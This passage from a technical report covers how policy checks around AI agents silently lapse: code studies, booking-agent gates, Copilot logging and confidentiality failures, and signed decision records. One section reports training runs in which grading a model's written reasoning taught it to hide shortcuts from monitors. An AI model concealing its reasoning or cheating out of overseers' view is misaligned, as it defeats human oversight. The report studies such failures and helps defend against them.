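|---|---|---|
| 198 severe failures (Yuan and colleagues) | 24% | No explicit error message |
| Timeout bugs (He and colleagues) | 60% | No error message |
| 100 partial failures (Lou and colleagues, 2020) | 15% | Lost or corrupt data, inconsistencies or wrong results |
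| 747 failures (Lou and colleagues, 2022) | 39% | A broken promise with no clear error signal |

A missing error message doesn't make a failure silent, since a frozen program may log nothing and still be obvious to its users. The two studies by Lou and colleagues also drew on different reports. The 2020 study used only reports marked as critical and left out complete crashes, while the 2022 study included less urgent reports and all kinds of failures.

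All four samples include only failures that somebody noticed and reported, so they probably undercount silent ones. They also can't show how often a system fails. If 39% of a system's known failures are silent, it could have one silent failure a year or one an hour.

### Checks around model calls in 40 agent systems

Weng and colleagues studied agents' code directly instead of relying on bug reports. In 40 open-source systems with 13.4 million lines of code, they found 496 call sites, which are places where a program sends a request to a model and uses the reply. They classified the constraints on each call by how strongly the program enforced them. For the rule against outside email, the three levels would look like this:

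| Level | How the mail rule works | How the constraint can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | The prompt tells the model not to email outside the company | The model makes a mistake or follows a conflicting instruction |
| Code-checked | A program checks the recipient before sending | The check has a bug |
| Capability-bound | The agent's only mail tool can't send outside the company | It can't, according to Weng and colleagues |

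The last entry is too optimistic for a whole organisation. Somebody still has to configure the agent's tools, and that configuration can drift. An agent with command-line access may also be able to send mail another way. But a capability limit has the advantage of not requiring a new decision for each email.

Of the constraints in the code, 70.5% were code-checked and 7.6% were capability-bound. The rest were prompt-only, including about two thirds of the constraints that shape the request. Code cannot check some prompt-only constraints, such as an instruction to reason carefully, but it could have checked the 268 that concerned the form of a reply. For example, TradingAgents, a financial analysis system, prompts a model for at most eight indicators with exact names, but its code checks only that the reply contains a tool call.

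A person who looks for missing checks by reading the code first may overlook whatever its programmer overlooked. The researchers therefore had AI agents work out each call site's expected contract, the constraints it needs, without seeing the code:

1. One agent read the code and described the purpose of the call, its inputs and how the program used the result. The description had to remain true even if someone replaced the prompt and every check.
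2. Another agent saw only this description. It considered how the call could go wrong and listed the constraints needed to prevent that. For each constraint, it had to give an example of a failure that could happen without it.
3. A separate agent saw only the code and listed the constraints that the code enforced.
4. A final agent compared the two lists and judged whether the code met each expected constraint.

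The agents produced 2,699 expected constraints, and the code did not fully meet 63% of them. In most of these cases, the code checked the right thing but only for some values or on some paths. Most call sites had checks on both sides of the call, but only 26 of 492 (5.3%) met their whole contract, and the median site met a third of its contract.

The 5.3% is so low partly because a site must meet every constraint to count. A site with four constraints, each with an independent 80% chance of being met, would meet all four only 41% of the time. The 63% and the median of a third are better measures of how much is missing. Still, given these figures, an auditor who only asks whether each call has checks around it would learn very little.

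Programs did more to keep an agent running than to limit what it could do. Among the constraints applied to model replies, 557 extracted the useful part, 479 handled or retried failures, and only 114 checked a value against a permitted list or range. Call sites that affected what the program did next had no better protection than the others.

Fail-open handling accounted for 146 of the 1,697 gaps and for 57 of the 130 cases (44%) in which the code permitted exactly what the expected contract prohibited.

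The researchers checked whether a bad reply from the model could reach code that would act on it and cause harm. They ruled this out for 1,407 gaps (83%), for example because another check would stop the reply or because the gap affected nothing important. Adding the missing constraint would have prevented or reduced the harm in only 114 cases (7%). Those 114 gaps came from 60 underlying faults. The researchers triggered 38 of the faults in practice, and small code changes stopped all 38 original failures. For 15 of the 22 faults they couldn't trigger, the model or its provider's safety system had declined to produce the harmful reply. A company could lose that protection by changing models, even without changing its code.

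By this test, adding the missing constraint would have helped in only one of the 146 cases, which makes fail-open handling look almost harmless. But the test is a poor fit for policy checks. It starts with a bad reply, whereas a checker often fails because it gets no reply. It also excludes faults in features that are off by default, so it would probably exclude Gemini CLI's optional policy enforcer, even though a company that turns the enforcer on relies on it.

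Other experts might have chosen different constraints for the contracts. Three of the researchers reviewed the agents' work and agreed with one another on nearly everything, but they mostly approved or corrected a model's suggestions instead of writing their own lists. The descriptions in step 1 could also have revealed some details of the code. Reviewers flagged 48 descriptions for this, but excluding them changed the share of unmet constraints by less than one percentage point. The study covers one version of each system and no closed-source products, so commercial agents could be better or worse.

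### What programmed checks changed in airline bookings

Reddy and colleagues measured silent errors by running agents instead of reading their code. GPT-4o-mini attempted each of 50 customer-service tasks for a simulated airline five times, and without added checks it failed in 176 of the 250 runs. The reported share of failures that left a wrong database but produced no tool error is 78%. If that figure applies to these 176 failures, about 137 runs, more than half the total, failed silently.

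Not all of these were policy violations, because an agent that forgets to make a requested change also leaves the database wrong. The researchers added four programmed checks, called "gates", that each enforce one of the airline's rules, and this produced a net gain of 31 successful runs. When they repeated the test with 15 new attempts per task, the success rate improved by almost the same amount, from 30.8% to 43.1%.

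The gain came mainly from the 26 tasks in which a gate rejected something, where the success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In the other 24, the rate rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26% of tasks in all five attempts, up from 8%.

The quality of the gates varied enormously:

| What the gate required | Calls rejected | Correct rejections |
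|---|---|---|
| Cancel only eligible bookings | 161 | 161 |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 |
| Apply the baggage rules | 42 | 2 |
| Keep the number of passengers unchanged | 9 | 9 |

The cancellation gate produced nearly all the benefit. The baggage gate was wrong 95% of the time, so counting its rejections as prevented violations would have been badly misleading. In a simulated shop where the tools already enforced the rules, adding gates didn't help. Success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, which could be chance, and one gate had a bug that blocked corrected requests.

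The gates also fail open. If one crashes, the software records the error and lets the change through, because the researchers didn't want faulty gates to block valid changes. That is reasonable in an experiment, but a company that copied the design for real bookings would let through changes that a crashed gate hadn't checked.

The results from newer models are less certain. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6% with the gates, but the researchers ran that test only once. They also wrote the gates for the same airline policy and tasks they used in the evaluation, so the benefit could be smaller elsewhere.

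### What carries over to agent controls

The findings on error handling apply most directly to agent policies, because hooks and checkers are ordinary programs. A search like Aspirator's, for handlers that only log an error, would work on a company's hooks with little change. The evidence on guarantees that fail later is also relevant, because a mail rule has to hold for months while people upgrade the agent, rename tools and move servers. If 40% of silent failures in databases and similar systems began after a period of correct behaviour, a successful test on rollout day is weak evidence that the rule still works months later.

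Lou and colleagues also found in their 2022 study that, for 74% of the broken promises, a single component had enough information to detect the problem. An executor can often tell by itself whether an email address is outside the company, but it has to compare its copy of the rules with the console's to tell whether its copy is current. Drift therefore belongs with the other 26%.

These percentages don't apply directly to agent policies, because people rarely complain when a rule lapses, while database users have a reason to report a broken guarantee. The silent share of agent failures could easily be higher than 39%, but these studies don't show by how much.

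Failures in conventional software are also easier to reproduce than an AI agent's. Yuan and colleagues found that 74% of the failures they studied would recur every time under the same sequence of events. A model given the same task twice may obey a rule in one run and break it in the next. If it breaks a rule that appears only in its prompt in 5% of runs, it will pass ten tests in a row about 60% of the time. A company would need 59 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. A rule checked by code normally gives the same answer to the same input, so far fewer tests are enough.

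Finally, researchers can tell when a database breaks a guarantee because its documentation usually defines correct behaviour. Reddy and colleagues' gates likewise depend on rules that a program can check against the booking record and the proposed change. A vague rule, such as one against alarming a client, has no such definition, so two managers reading the same email might disagree about whether the rule had stopped applying.

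## Incidents: how long lapses lasted and who noticed

Few public accounts of a lapsed AI rule include enough dates to show how long the lapse lasted. The most detailed accounts concern Microsoft's Copilot assistants and the rules AI developers set for training their models, and even these usually lack a start date.

### Confidential emails in Copilot's answers

Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat answers questions using a worker's emails and files. A company can label a message "Confidential" and write a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that keeps Copilot from using anything with that label. In early 2026, such rules failed to cover the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes the service advisory of 3 February, in which Microsoft blamed a "code issue".

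Customers had first reported the problem on 21 January, 13 days before the advisory. It is unclear when the problem began. CPO Magazine notes that Copilot Chat's features had been reaching business customers since September 2025, and that confidential emails from before 20 February 2026 may have been affected. The lapse therefore lasted at least about two weeks, and possibly more than five months. Tom's Guide's *Microsoft confirms Copilot bug let its AI read sensitive and confidential emails* reports that Microsoft did not say how many organisations were affected, but tagged the issue as an "advisory", which usually means a limited one.

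When the rule works, users can see that Copilot is withholding something. Office 365 for IT Pros describes a test with a confidential message about a fictitious "Project Bunny", in which Copilot replied that it had found an email but could not disclose the content. During the lapse, a user would have got an ordinary summary of something they had written themselves, which few people would report as a fault. The writer, who runs a site about Microsoft 365, hadn't noticed the problem in his own organisation.

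GMX reports that Microsoft told the BBC its "access controls and data protection policies remained intact" and that nobody gained access to information they weren't already allowed to see. That limits the harm, but the DLP rule is meant to keep labelled content away from Copilot regardless of who is asking, and a policy can be intact without being applied.

Microsoft fixed the fault with a worldwide configuration update. It later announced, in a notice titled *Data Loss Prevention*, that users would see a standard message whenever a DLP policy keeps content from Copilot. The message confirms that a rule has worked, but someone would have to notice its absence to detect a lapse.

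### Agents that stayed available after a ban

Another Copilot lapse involved `NoUsersCanAccessAgent`, a policy administrators used to keep staff from accessing agents. In August 2025, Digital Watch's *Copilot policy flaw allows unauthorized access to AI agents* reported that Copilot was not enforcing it and that staff could still install some agents, including ExpenseTrackerBot and HRQueryAgent. NCC-CSIRT's *Microsoft Copilot Agent Policy Let Any Users Access AI Agents*, a notice from Nigeria's communications regulator, links the problem to Microsoft's release of 107 agents in May. If the lapse began then, it had lasted about three months when these reports appeared. This case is less certain than the email one because both reports are second-hand and neither the cause nor the number of affected companies is known.

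Administrators had to block each agent with a separate command instead of relying on a single rule. Any agent Microsoft adds later is therefore available until someone blocks it. If all 107 agents needed blocking and an administrator handled each one correctly 99% of the time, there would be a 66% chance of missing at least one.

### Missing audit records

Companies use audit logs to find out who opened which files. In 2025 Copilot sometimes summarised a file without recording which file it had used. Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio noticed this on 4 July while testing a product that relied on the log, he writes in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. Korman describes the log as empty, while Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) explains that Copilot recorded the event without the file's name. Either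 way, an auditor who searched for the file would not find that Copilot had read it.

Microsoft finished its fix on 17 August, 44 days after Korman noticed the fault. But Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had reported the same problem a year earlier, so the log was probably unreliable for at least that long. A user could cause the gap on purpose, but Korman found it by accident, so he thinks any organisation that used Copilot before 18 August may have an incomplete log. A hospital that has to show who has read a patient's file can't tell from such a log whether anyone is missing.

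Other records were missing from Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Microsoft's documentation listed the administrative actions that it logged by default for every customer. In August 2025, researchers at the monitoring company Datadog carried out some of those actions, waited 24 hours and compared the log with the list. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that four kinds of action had left no record:

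- changing how users sign in to an agent
- changing the settings for the agent's own activity log
- sharing the agent with other people
- publishing a new version

An employee could therefore have opened an agent to anonymous users by mistake, and the company would have had no record of the change. Datadog reported the gaps on 2 September, and Microsoft fixed them by 5 October. Datadog had also reported a fifth action, but Microsoft replied that its logging was working as intended and changed the documentation to match.

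Datadog confirmed on 15 October that Copilot Studio was logging all four actions after the fix, but by 13 November two of them were missing again. Those two later appeared in some tests but not others, and in March 2026 Microsoft's engineers said they couldn't reproduce the fault. A customer who had tested the log only in mid-October would have concluded that it was reliable. Datadog has an interest in the subject because it sells products that analyse these logs, but any customer could repeat its test.

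On 2 September 2024, Microsoft was fixing a bug in its log collection service when the fix triggered another bug in its monitoring agents, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*. These agents are ordinary programs that upload logs, not AI agents. The customers' services kept running, but their security logs had gaps, and an alert can't go off if the log entry it depends on never arrives. Petri's *Microsoft Loses Over Two Weeks of Security Logs for Cloud Services* lists the affected products, which include Entra and the security monitoring service Sentinel.

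Microsoft detected this fault itself on 5 September and began restarting the programs regularly as a workaround. In a notice quoted by Business Insider, it told customers that the problem ended on 19 September. Mitiga, a security company, gives the end date as 3 October, perhaps because the restarts improved log collection without fully repairing it. Microsoft eventually reversed the change that caused the fault.

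### When AI developers break their own training rules

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought (CoT), before they answer or act. Developers read it for signs that a model is cheating or means harm. In reinforcement learning, a program or another model scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the scorer has access to the reasoning, the model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts without behaving any better. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI therefore try to keep the reasoning out of the scoring, but all three have disclosed including it by mistake.

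Google's disclosure has the clearest evidence of harm. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% reflects the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

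An engineer who counted only the suspicious words would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half. In a comparable run where the scorer couldn't see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. It is unclear how Google discovered the mistake.

Anthropic disclosed a larger exposure in April 2026. A technical error had given the scoring code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much this changed the models' reasoning, but considers it plausible that the error affected their ability to reason opaquely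 or keep secrets.

In its description of the error, Anthropic doesn't say how staff found it. The company checked its training tasks in advance and monitored the training, but by its own account it was looking for tasks that rewarded cheating and for signs of bad behaviour. Those checks wouldn't necessarily reveal what the scoring code could read.

This was at least Anthropic's second such error, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* by Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. An earlier one had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Redwood also discusses the older Claude Opus 4, for which Anthropic seems not to have clearly decided whether to keep the reasoning out of scoring, so it is doubtful that there was a rule to lapse.

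Redwood argues that reading 100 random inputs to the scoring code would probably have revealed the 8% error. The chance that none of the 100 would contain exposed reasoning is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same sample would have had at most a 1% chance of catching the earlier error, and a 95% chance would have required at least 30,000 inputs. Whoever reads the inputs also has to know that visible reasoning is a fault. For exposures too rare to find by reading, Redwood suggests an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in a transcript and checks whether the score changes. It estimates that a fairly reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up, though it admits it is speculating about how Anthropic works internally.

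Redwood Research praised OpenAI in a post for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training scores. OpenAI then built an automatic detector and found that, in some past training runs, the models grading the attempts had seen the reasoning. This happened in 1.5% of the attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's account.

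OpenAI concluded that the exposure probably did little damage. Showing the grader the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grades, and a score for how well the reasoning reveals a model's behaviour stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research mostly agrees, and estimates that this evidence removed 80% of the concern the error would otherwise have caused. It still sees a small chance that training taught the models to stop mentioning something rare. For example, a model might have admitted to a harmful goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts and received lower grades only for those. Neither of OpenAI's measurements would reliably detect that.

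### Who noticed, and how long repairs took

In all four Copilot cases, the first people known to have noticed were outside Microsoft. Korman and Datadog had an advantage over ordinary customers because they had just performed an action and knew what the log should contain. Someone who reads only the log has no reason to suspect a missing entry.

People notice a failure much sooner when it stops work or causes visible damage, as they did with the Google Cloud outage of June 2025 and the deletions in Summer Yue's inbox.

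Early detection didn't guarantee a quick repair. Microsoft noticed its lost security logs within three days but took another two weeks to put its workaround in place. It fixed the Copilot Studio gaps about a month after Datadog's report, but two of them came back. Only customers who know about a lapse can protect themselves during the repair, for instance by keeping Copilot away from their most sensitive files until the log is reliable again.

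### What the public record leaves out

Like the bug reports in the software studies, public accounts of incidents leave out lapses that nobody found. They also leave out those that a company found and fixed quietly. This could explain why outsiders were the first to notice the fault in all four Copilot cases, since any that Microsoft's engineers caught first might never have become public.

Disclosure is often voluntary. Microsoft rated the audit-log fault "important" but not "critical", and didn't give it an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft told Korman on 14 August 2025 that it had no plans to inform customers, and the public knows the details mainly because he published them.

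Incident databases depend on the same publicity. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* is based on Korman's disclosure, and the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) cites a news article about the fault. Counting the two entries as independent reports would overstate the evidence.

Even when a company notifies its customers, the public may not learn the scope. Microsoft told customers privately about the lost security logs before Business Insider reported on them. The company said it had notified everyone affected, but the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two customers who had lost data and hadn't heard from Microsoft, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

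The incident record is a poor basis for ranking companies. Microsoft has many business customers and outside researchers who examine its products, so its faults are more likely to become public. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI published their own training errors, and a developer that has published none may not have looked for any. Redwood's praise for OpenAI was reasonable given the public evidence at the time, but it turned out to be wrong.

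The recorded durations are also biased, in opposite directions. Long lapses are overrepresented because people have more time to notice them. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that somebody notices a lapse, and that unnoticed lapses end by accident, for example when an update replaces the faulty code. A ten-day lapse then has about a 10% chance of being discovered, compared with 95% for a 300-day lapse. But when the start date is unknown, the recorded duration is too short because it covers only the period after somebody noticed the lapse. There are too few cases to tell which bias is larger.

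| Lapse | Began | Who noticed, and when | Known duration | Known extent | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot used confidential emails | Unknown | Customers, by 21 January 2026 | At least about two weeks | Two mail folders; number of customers unknown | Configuration update |
| Copilot ignored a ban on agents | Unknown, possibly May 2025 | Administrators, by August 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Administrators blocked agents one at a time |
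| Copilot's audit log omitted files | Unknown | Bargury, about a year before the fix | About a year | Unknown | Fix completed on 17 August 2025 |
| Copilot Studio didn't log some changes | Unknown | Datadog, 29 August 2025 | At least four weeks, then nearly four more months for two actions | Four kinds of action; number of customers unknown | Fix in October 2025; two actions still unreliable in March 2026 |
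| Microsoft lost security logs | 2 September 2024 | Microsoft, 5 September 2024 | 17 to 31 days | Several cloud services; number of customers unknown | Regular restarts, then reversal of the faulty change |
| Google's penalty applied to reasoning | Unknown | Not stated | One training run | No production model | Scorer couldn't see the reasoning in a comparable run |
| Anthropic's scoring code saw reasoning | Unknown | Not stated | Training of three models | About 8% of episodes for Mythos Preview | Not stated |
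| OpenAI's graders saw reasoning | Unknown | OpenAI's detector, after training | Unknown | 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking | Automatic detector |

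## Proof that a rule was applied to an action

If a checker doesn't run on an action, its log has no entry for that action. If the log lists 4,000 approved emails and no errors, the agent may have sent 4,000 emails or 5,000. Signing the log doesn't reveal missing entries, because a signature protects only the entries that exist.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses an invented firm to illustrate the problem. The firm requires a person to approve every outside email with an attachment. One such email goes out after a user confirms it in the agent's chat window. The agent's log contains the confirmation and the mail gateway's log contains the delivery, but the server that issues approvals has none for that email. An auditor can discover the missing approval only by comparing separate logs, after the recipient already has the attachment. Zhao therefore suggests that the gateway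 check for an approval before it delivers anything.

The same idea works for any rule. An executor usually acts unless something stops it. If it instead requires proof that the checker approved this particular action, a missing check blocks the action, and the person waiting for it will probably complain.

### How a decision record works

The proof is a decision record, which the checker creates for each action:

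1. The agent proposes an email. The software puts the request into a standard form and calculates its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the request changes.
2. The checker compares the email with the rules. It then creates a record with the fingerprint, a hash of the rule set, the verdict and an expiry time, and signs it with a secret key.
3. The executor recalculates the fingerprint from the email it is about to send. It also checks the signature, the rule set, the verdict and the expiry time.
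4. If everything matches, the executor marks the record as used and sends the email. Otherwise it refuses.

The standard form prevents pointless refusals. *Faramesh* (2026) gives three versions of an email request that differ only in field order, a trailing space and an empty extra field. All three reduce to the same text before hashing. But a real change should require a new check. In *ZeroGate* (2026), an approval to write data covers one exact action, and even writing less data needs a new approval if the fingerprint changes.

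Marking records as used prevents one approval from covering many actions. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which each request carries a signed token. The tokens never expire and the prototype doesn't track which ones it has seen, so an exact copy of an earlier request would pass the signature check. In a mail system with this gap, a faulty retry loop could send the same message 50 times on a single approval.

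### One record and seven faults

Suppose an agent wants to email a report to a colleague, which the mail rule permits. The checker issues this record:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Action | mail-20481 |
| Fingerprint | 7c1e…, from the recipient, text and attachments |
| Rule set | Version 57, hash b93d… |
| Verdict | Allow |
| Issued | 10:02:11 |
| Expires | 10:03:11 |
| Signature | Made with the checker's key |

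Several things could go wrong with this email:

| Fault | What the executor receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The checker crashes | No record | Email blocked |
| The checker misses its deadline | No record in time | Email blocked |
| The checker still has last week's rules | A record for version 56 | Email blocked |
| The agent's software skips the checker | No record | Email blocked |
| The software changes the recipient after the check | A fingerprint of a different email | Email blocked |
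| The rule wrongly treats contractors as colleagues | A valid record | Email sent |
| The checker overlooks client data in an attachment | A valid record | Email sent |

The last two faults are wrong verdicts, which a decision record can't prevent. As *ZeroGate* points out, a signature doesn't prove that the procedure behind a decision was sound. But once somebody finds the mistake, the records identify every email the faulty version approved.

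Blocking the other five faults depends on how the executor is set up. It can detect last week's rules only if it gets the current version from somewhere other than the checker. It also has to be the only way to send mail, because an agent with the mail account's password can use a command-line program that doesn't require a record. In the design by Ali and colleagues, the agent therefore holds no credentials for its tools, and a gateway adds them after approving a request. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) likewise requires agents to have no standing credentials for making changes.

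The checker must also create a record only after a real check. Gemini CLI's policy enforcer returns an ordinary "allow" after a network error, and if it signed its verdicts, that approval would have a valid signature. A skipped check is harder to miss if the record lists the result of every rule. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) reports that Oathpost, a system that checks agents' tool calls, lists these results when it loses access to the store that holds its rate counters. For some agents, it then decides without the rules that need those counters, but records them as "not evaluated" instead of passed. An executor could refuse any record with an unevaluated rule. A record could also include the number of bytes the checker read, so that the executor can detect a check that covered only the start of an email.

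### Proving that the rules are complete and current

The hash in a decision record identifies the rules the checker used, but doesn't show that the set was complete or current. To allow both to be checked, a company can publish a signed manifest, a short file that might give the version (57), the number of rules (250), their hash and an expiry time. When the checker loads the rules, it compares them with the manifest and doesn't start if anything differs.

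A download that stops after 100 rules fails the count check. If the list changes while its pages are being downloaded, the result can have the right number of rules but the wrong ones, so the count matches but the hash doesn't. The publisher can also put an end marker after the last rule, such as "end of version 57", so that a program can detect a truncated file even without the manifest. The count and the marker are redundant when the hash is correct, but they help an engineer work out what went wrong when it isn't.

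The checker should hash both the policy file it downloaded and the rules it has loaded and will apply, because a file can arrive intact and still lose a rule during loading. Claude Code, for example, skips a malformed permission rule and keeps the rest. *CATP* (2026), which describes a protocol for authorising agents' actions, points out that signing a log entry doesn't identify a policy the software loaded earlier, so the software has to record the policy it used along with the full action.

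The expiry time is there to catch outdated rules. A count and a hash can't do this, because last month's rules still match last month's manifest.

The Update Framework, a specification for software updates that dates from 2009, uses two signed files in this way. The snapshot file lists the version number of every file that describes the available software. The timestamp file contains the version number and hash of the latest snapshot, and an automated process signs a new one frequently. According to The Update Framework, a client must stop the update if:

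- the timestamp file has expired
- the snapshot doesn't match the hash in the timestamp file
- a version number is lower than the one the client already has
- the snapshot no longer lists a file that it used to list

The designers wanted to stop attackers from feeding clients old or mismatched files, but the same checks also catch accidents. If a company keeps its mail, payment and deletion rules in separate files and a publishing error leaves out the mail file, the last check detects that it is missing. The framework can also put version numbers in file names, so a client can finish reading version 57 while the publisher writes version 58.

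When a check fails, the framework stops the update but leaves the installed software alone, and the surrounding program decides what to do next. With policies, a checker could then keep enforcing old rules indefinitely, so it should stop issuing decision records once its timestamp file has expired. If each timestamp lasts an hour, a checker whose clock is right can't use outdated rules for more than an hour after a change. But if the signing process fails for longer than that, every agent stops.

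### Proving that a log is complete

CloudTrail, which logs activity in customers' AWS accounts, applies a similar method to its logs. According to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, CloudTrail creates a signed digest file every hour, containing a hash of each log file from that hour and the signature of the previous digest. A customer can therefore tell whether logs are missing or, in AWS's words, "assert positively" that CloudTrail delivered none in a given period.

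The digests protect a customer only if somebody checks them. AWS provides a command that starts with the latest digest, works backwards and reports any period it can't validate. In one of AWS's sample outputs, 22 of 23 digest files are valid, as are 63 of 63 log files. The log file count leaves out the files listed in the invalid digest, because the command can't check them, so anyone who reads only that line will miss the gap. The digests also cover only what CloudTrail delivered, so they will all still be valid if an action never produced a log entry.

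Decision records can disappear too, for instance if a database crashes before saving the latest ones. Shaw tested whether Oathpost's records survive such faults. Oathpost saves each decision in a database before it answers, and returns an error if it can't. Each saved record contains a hash that also covers the previous record's hash, so changing an old record breaks the chain of hashes.

A separate program sent 30 requests a second and kept its own list of the answers. Shaw tested 13 kinds of fault, such as crashing the database, cutting the network or filling the disk, and caused the fault in the middle of each run. Each kind had five runs, as did a fault-free comparison. Of 155,946 requests, 125,112 received a decision, and each decision had exactly one record.

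Shaw then repeated the database crash with a setting that lets the database confirm a record before writing it to disk. Across five runs, seven decisions that the program had already received were missing from the database. The lost records were the newest ones, so the remaining links were intact and every chain still passed verification. The loss could be detected only by checking the database against the program's own list of answers.

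This result matters because many systems save their records afterwards. Shaw cites one language-model gateway whose first audit queue worked that way and silently lost data in production. Shaw tested Oathpost on only one laptop, with five repetitions per fault, and didn't test a power cut.

A decision record also doesn't prove that the action happened. In Shaw's runs, 287 requests had a record although the program never received an answer, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the two-second deadline that Oathpost's client software uses. An agent that fails closed would have refused those actions. An auditor who counted each record as a sent email would overcount, so the executor should add its own entry after it completes an action.

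### What current tools show

Open Policy Agent, a program that other software queries for policy decisions, records much of what a decision record needs. According to its *Decision Logs* documentation, an entry can include a decision ID, the input, the result, the time and the revision of each bundle (package of rules) behind the decision. If a bundle's current revision is 57 and an entry shows 56, the checker was using outdated rules.

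These entries are less useful as proof. The listed fields include no signature or expiry time, and Open Policy Agent uploads the entries periodically instead of saving each one before it answers. It drops entries that exceed a rate limit, if the company has set one. Administrators can also write rules that drop certain entries. One example in the documentation drops the entries for all approved requests to a particular service, which saves space but removes the evidence for actions that went ahead.

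Claude Code reports on the policy as a whole. A user can run `claude doctor`, a diagnostic command, to see what happened when Claude Code tried to download the company's settings. Anthropic lists four outcomes:

| Outcome | What it means |
|---|---|
| Loaded | The company's settings arrived |
| Not configured | The company has set no policy in the console |
| Failed | The download failed; the line gives the cause and whether a saved policy still applies |
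| Skipped | Claude Code didn't try to download the settings; the line gives the reason |

Without this line, the last three outcomes could look the same to a user, because no new policy arrives in any of them. "Skipped" is the easiest to overlook. If a developer sets a different API address in the command shell, Claude Code doesn't try to download the settings, so there is no download error.

Somebody still has to run the command on the right machine. A company could have its scheduled jobs run it first and start the agent only if the settings have loaded. Even then, Anthropic's list doesn't include a version number or hash, so "loaded" doesn't prove that the machine has the latest policy. Loaded status also doesn't show that a rule's pattern matches the mail tool.

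The desktop app's November 2026 notice about settings that haven't loaded appears without the user running a command. According to Anthropic's changelog, a second notice appears once the settings load, so a user who sees only the first knows they still haven't loaded. The same release added a notice for when auto mode's check has no answer for a subagent's tool call. Previously, the main view didn't show when this happened.

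The console's audit log shows who changed a policy setting, with references to the old and new values. A hook on each machine can log edits to local settings files, but Claude Code doesn't run that hook when new settings arrive from the console. A company that relies on the hook would therefore have a record of the administrator's change but not of when each laptop received it.

### Signed and attested guardrails

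Several 2026 papers measure the overhead of stronger evidence. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) and *Notarized Agents* (2026) both use ordinary digital signatures. In *Notarized Agents*, the service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt, so the evidence doesn't depend on the agent's own log.

The other two use hardware attestation, in which a program runs in an isolated environment and the platform signs a statement of which code ran. *KNOX* (2026) does this for four guards that monitor an agent. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) does it for an OpenClaw agent and its guardrail, so that users can check whether a developer ran the guardrail.

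| System | Added time | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| *Authenticated Workflows* | About 0.2 milliseconds to sign and verify | – |
| *Notarized Agents* | About 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 to verify it | 467 bytes per receipt |
| *KNOX* | 3.7 to 4.6 milliseconds per hardware attestation | Less than 1% extra computation in total |
| Jin and colleagues | Replies and guardrail checks 25% to 38% slower, plus about 100 milliseconds per attestation | A server that costs 18.5 times as much |

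The last two rows aren't directly comparable. KNOX's figure covers producing and attesting the evidence, while Jin and colleagues compared running an agent inside the isolated environment with running it outside, including the encryption and rerouted network traffic that isolation requires. Their cost ratio also reflects a small absolute difference, since the more expensive server cost about 19 cents an hour.

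In the researchers' tests, verification caught every change to the guardrail's code, the attestation or the agent's reply. It would also expose a developer who had left the guardrail out by mistake. But Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails tested, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in the test data. Nearly half of the unsafe messages would therefore have passed with genuine proof that the guardrail had checked them. The researchers warn developers not to advertise such a proof as evidence of safety.

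### Latency, storage and privacy

Signatures add little delay compared with the checks themselves. *Authenticated Workflows* reports 0.2 milliseconds for signatures and 150 to 500 milliseconds for a check that uses a language model. However, the signature figure doesn't include the time to save the record safely, because the system writes its audit log in the background.

Saving each record first is much slower. In Shaw's tests, a single program writing one record at a time took about 16 milliseconds per record, and at low load the writing took up about 45% of the server's time per decision. Oathpost adds each customer's records to a single chain in order, which limits how many decisions that customer can get. The typical limit was 58.5 decisions per second, or about five million a day, with 99% of answers arriving within half a second. A company whose agents make ten million calls a day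 would need several chains or a faster design. Four customers with separate chains together completed about 3.1 times as many decisions as one.

The receipts need little storage by comparison. Ten million receipts a day, at 467 bytes each, take up about 4.7 gigabytes. The EU AI Act will require companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, which at that rate comes to about 850 gigabytes.

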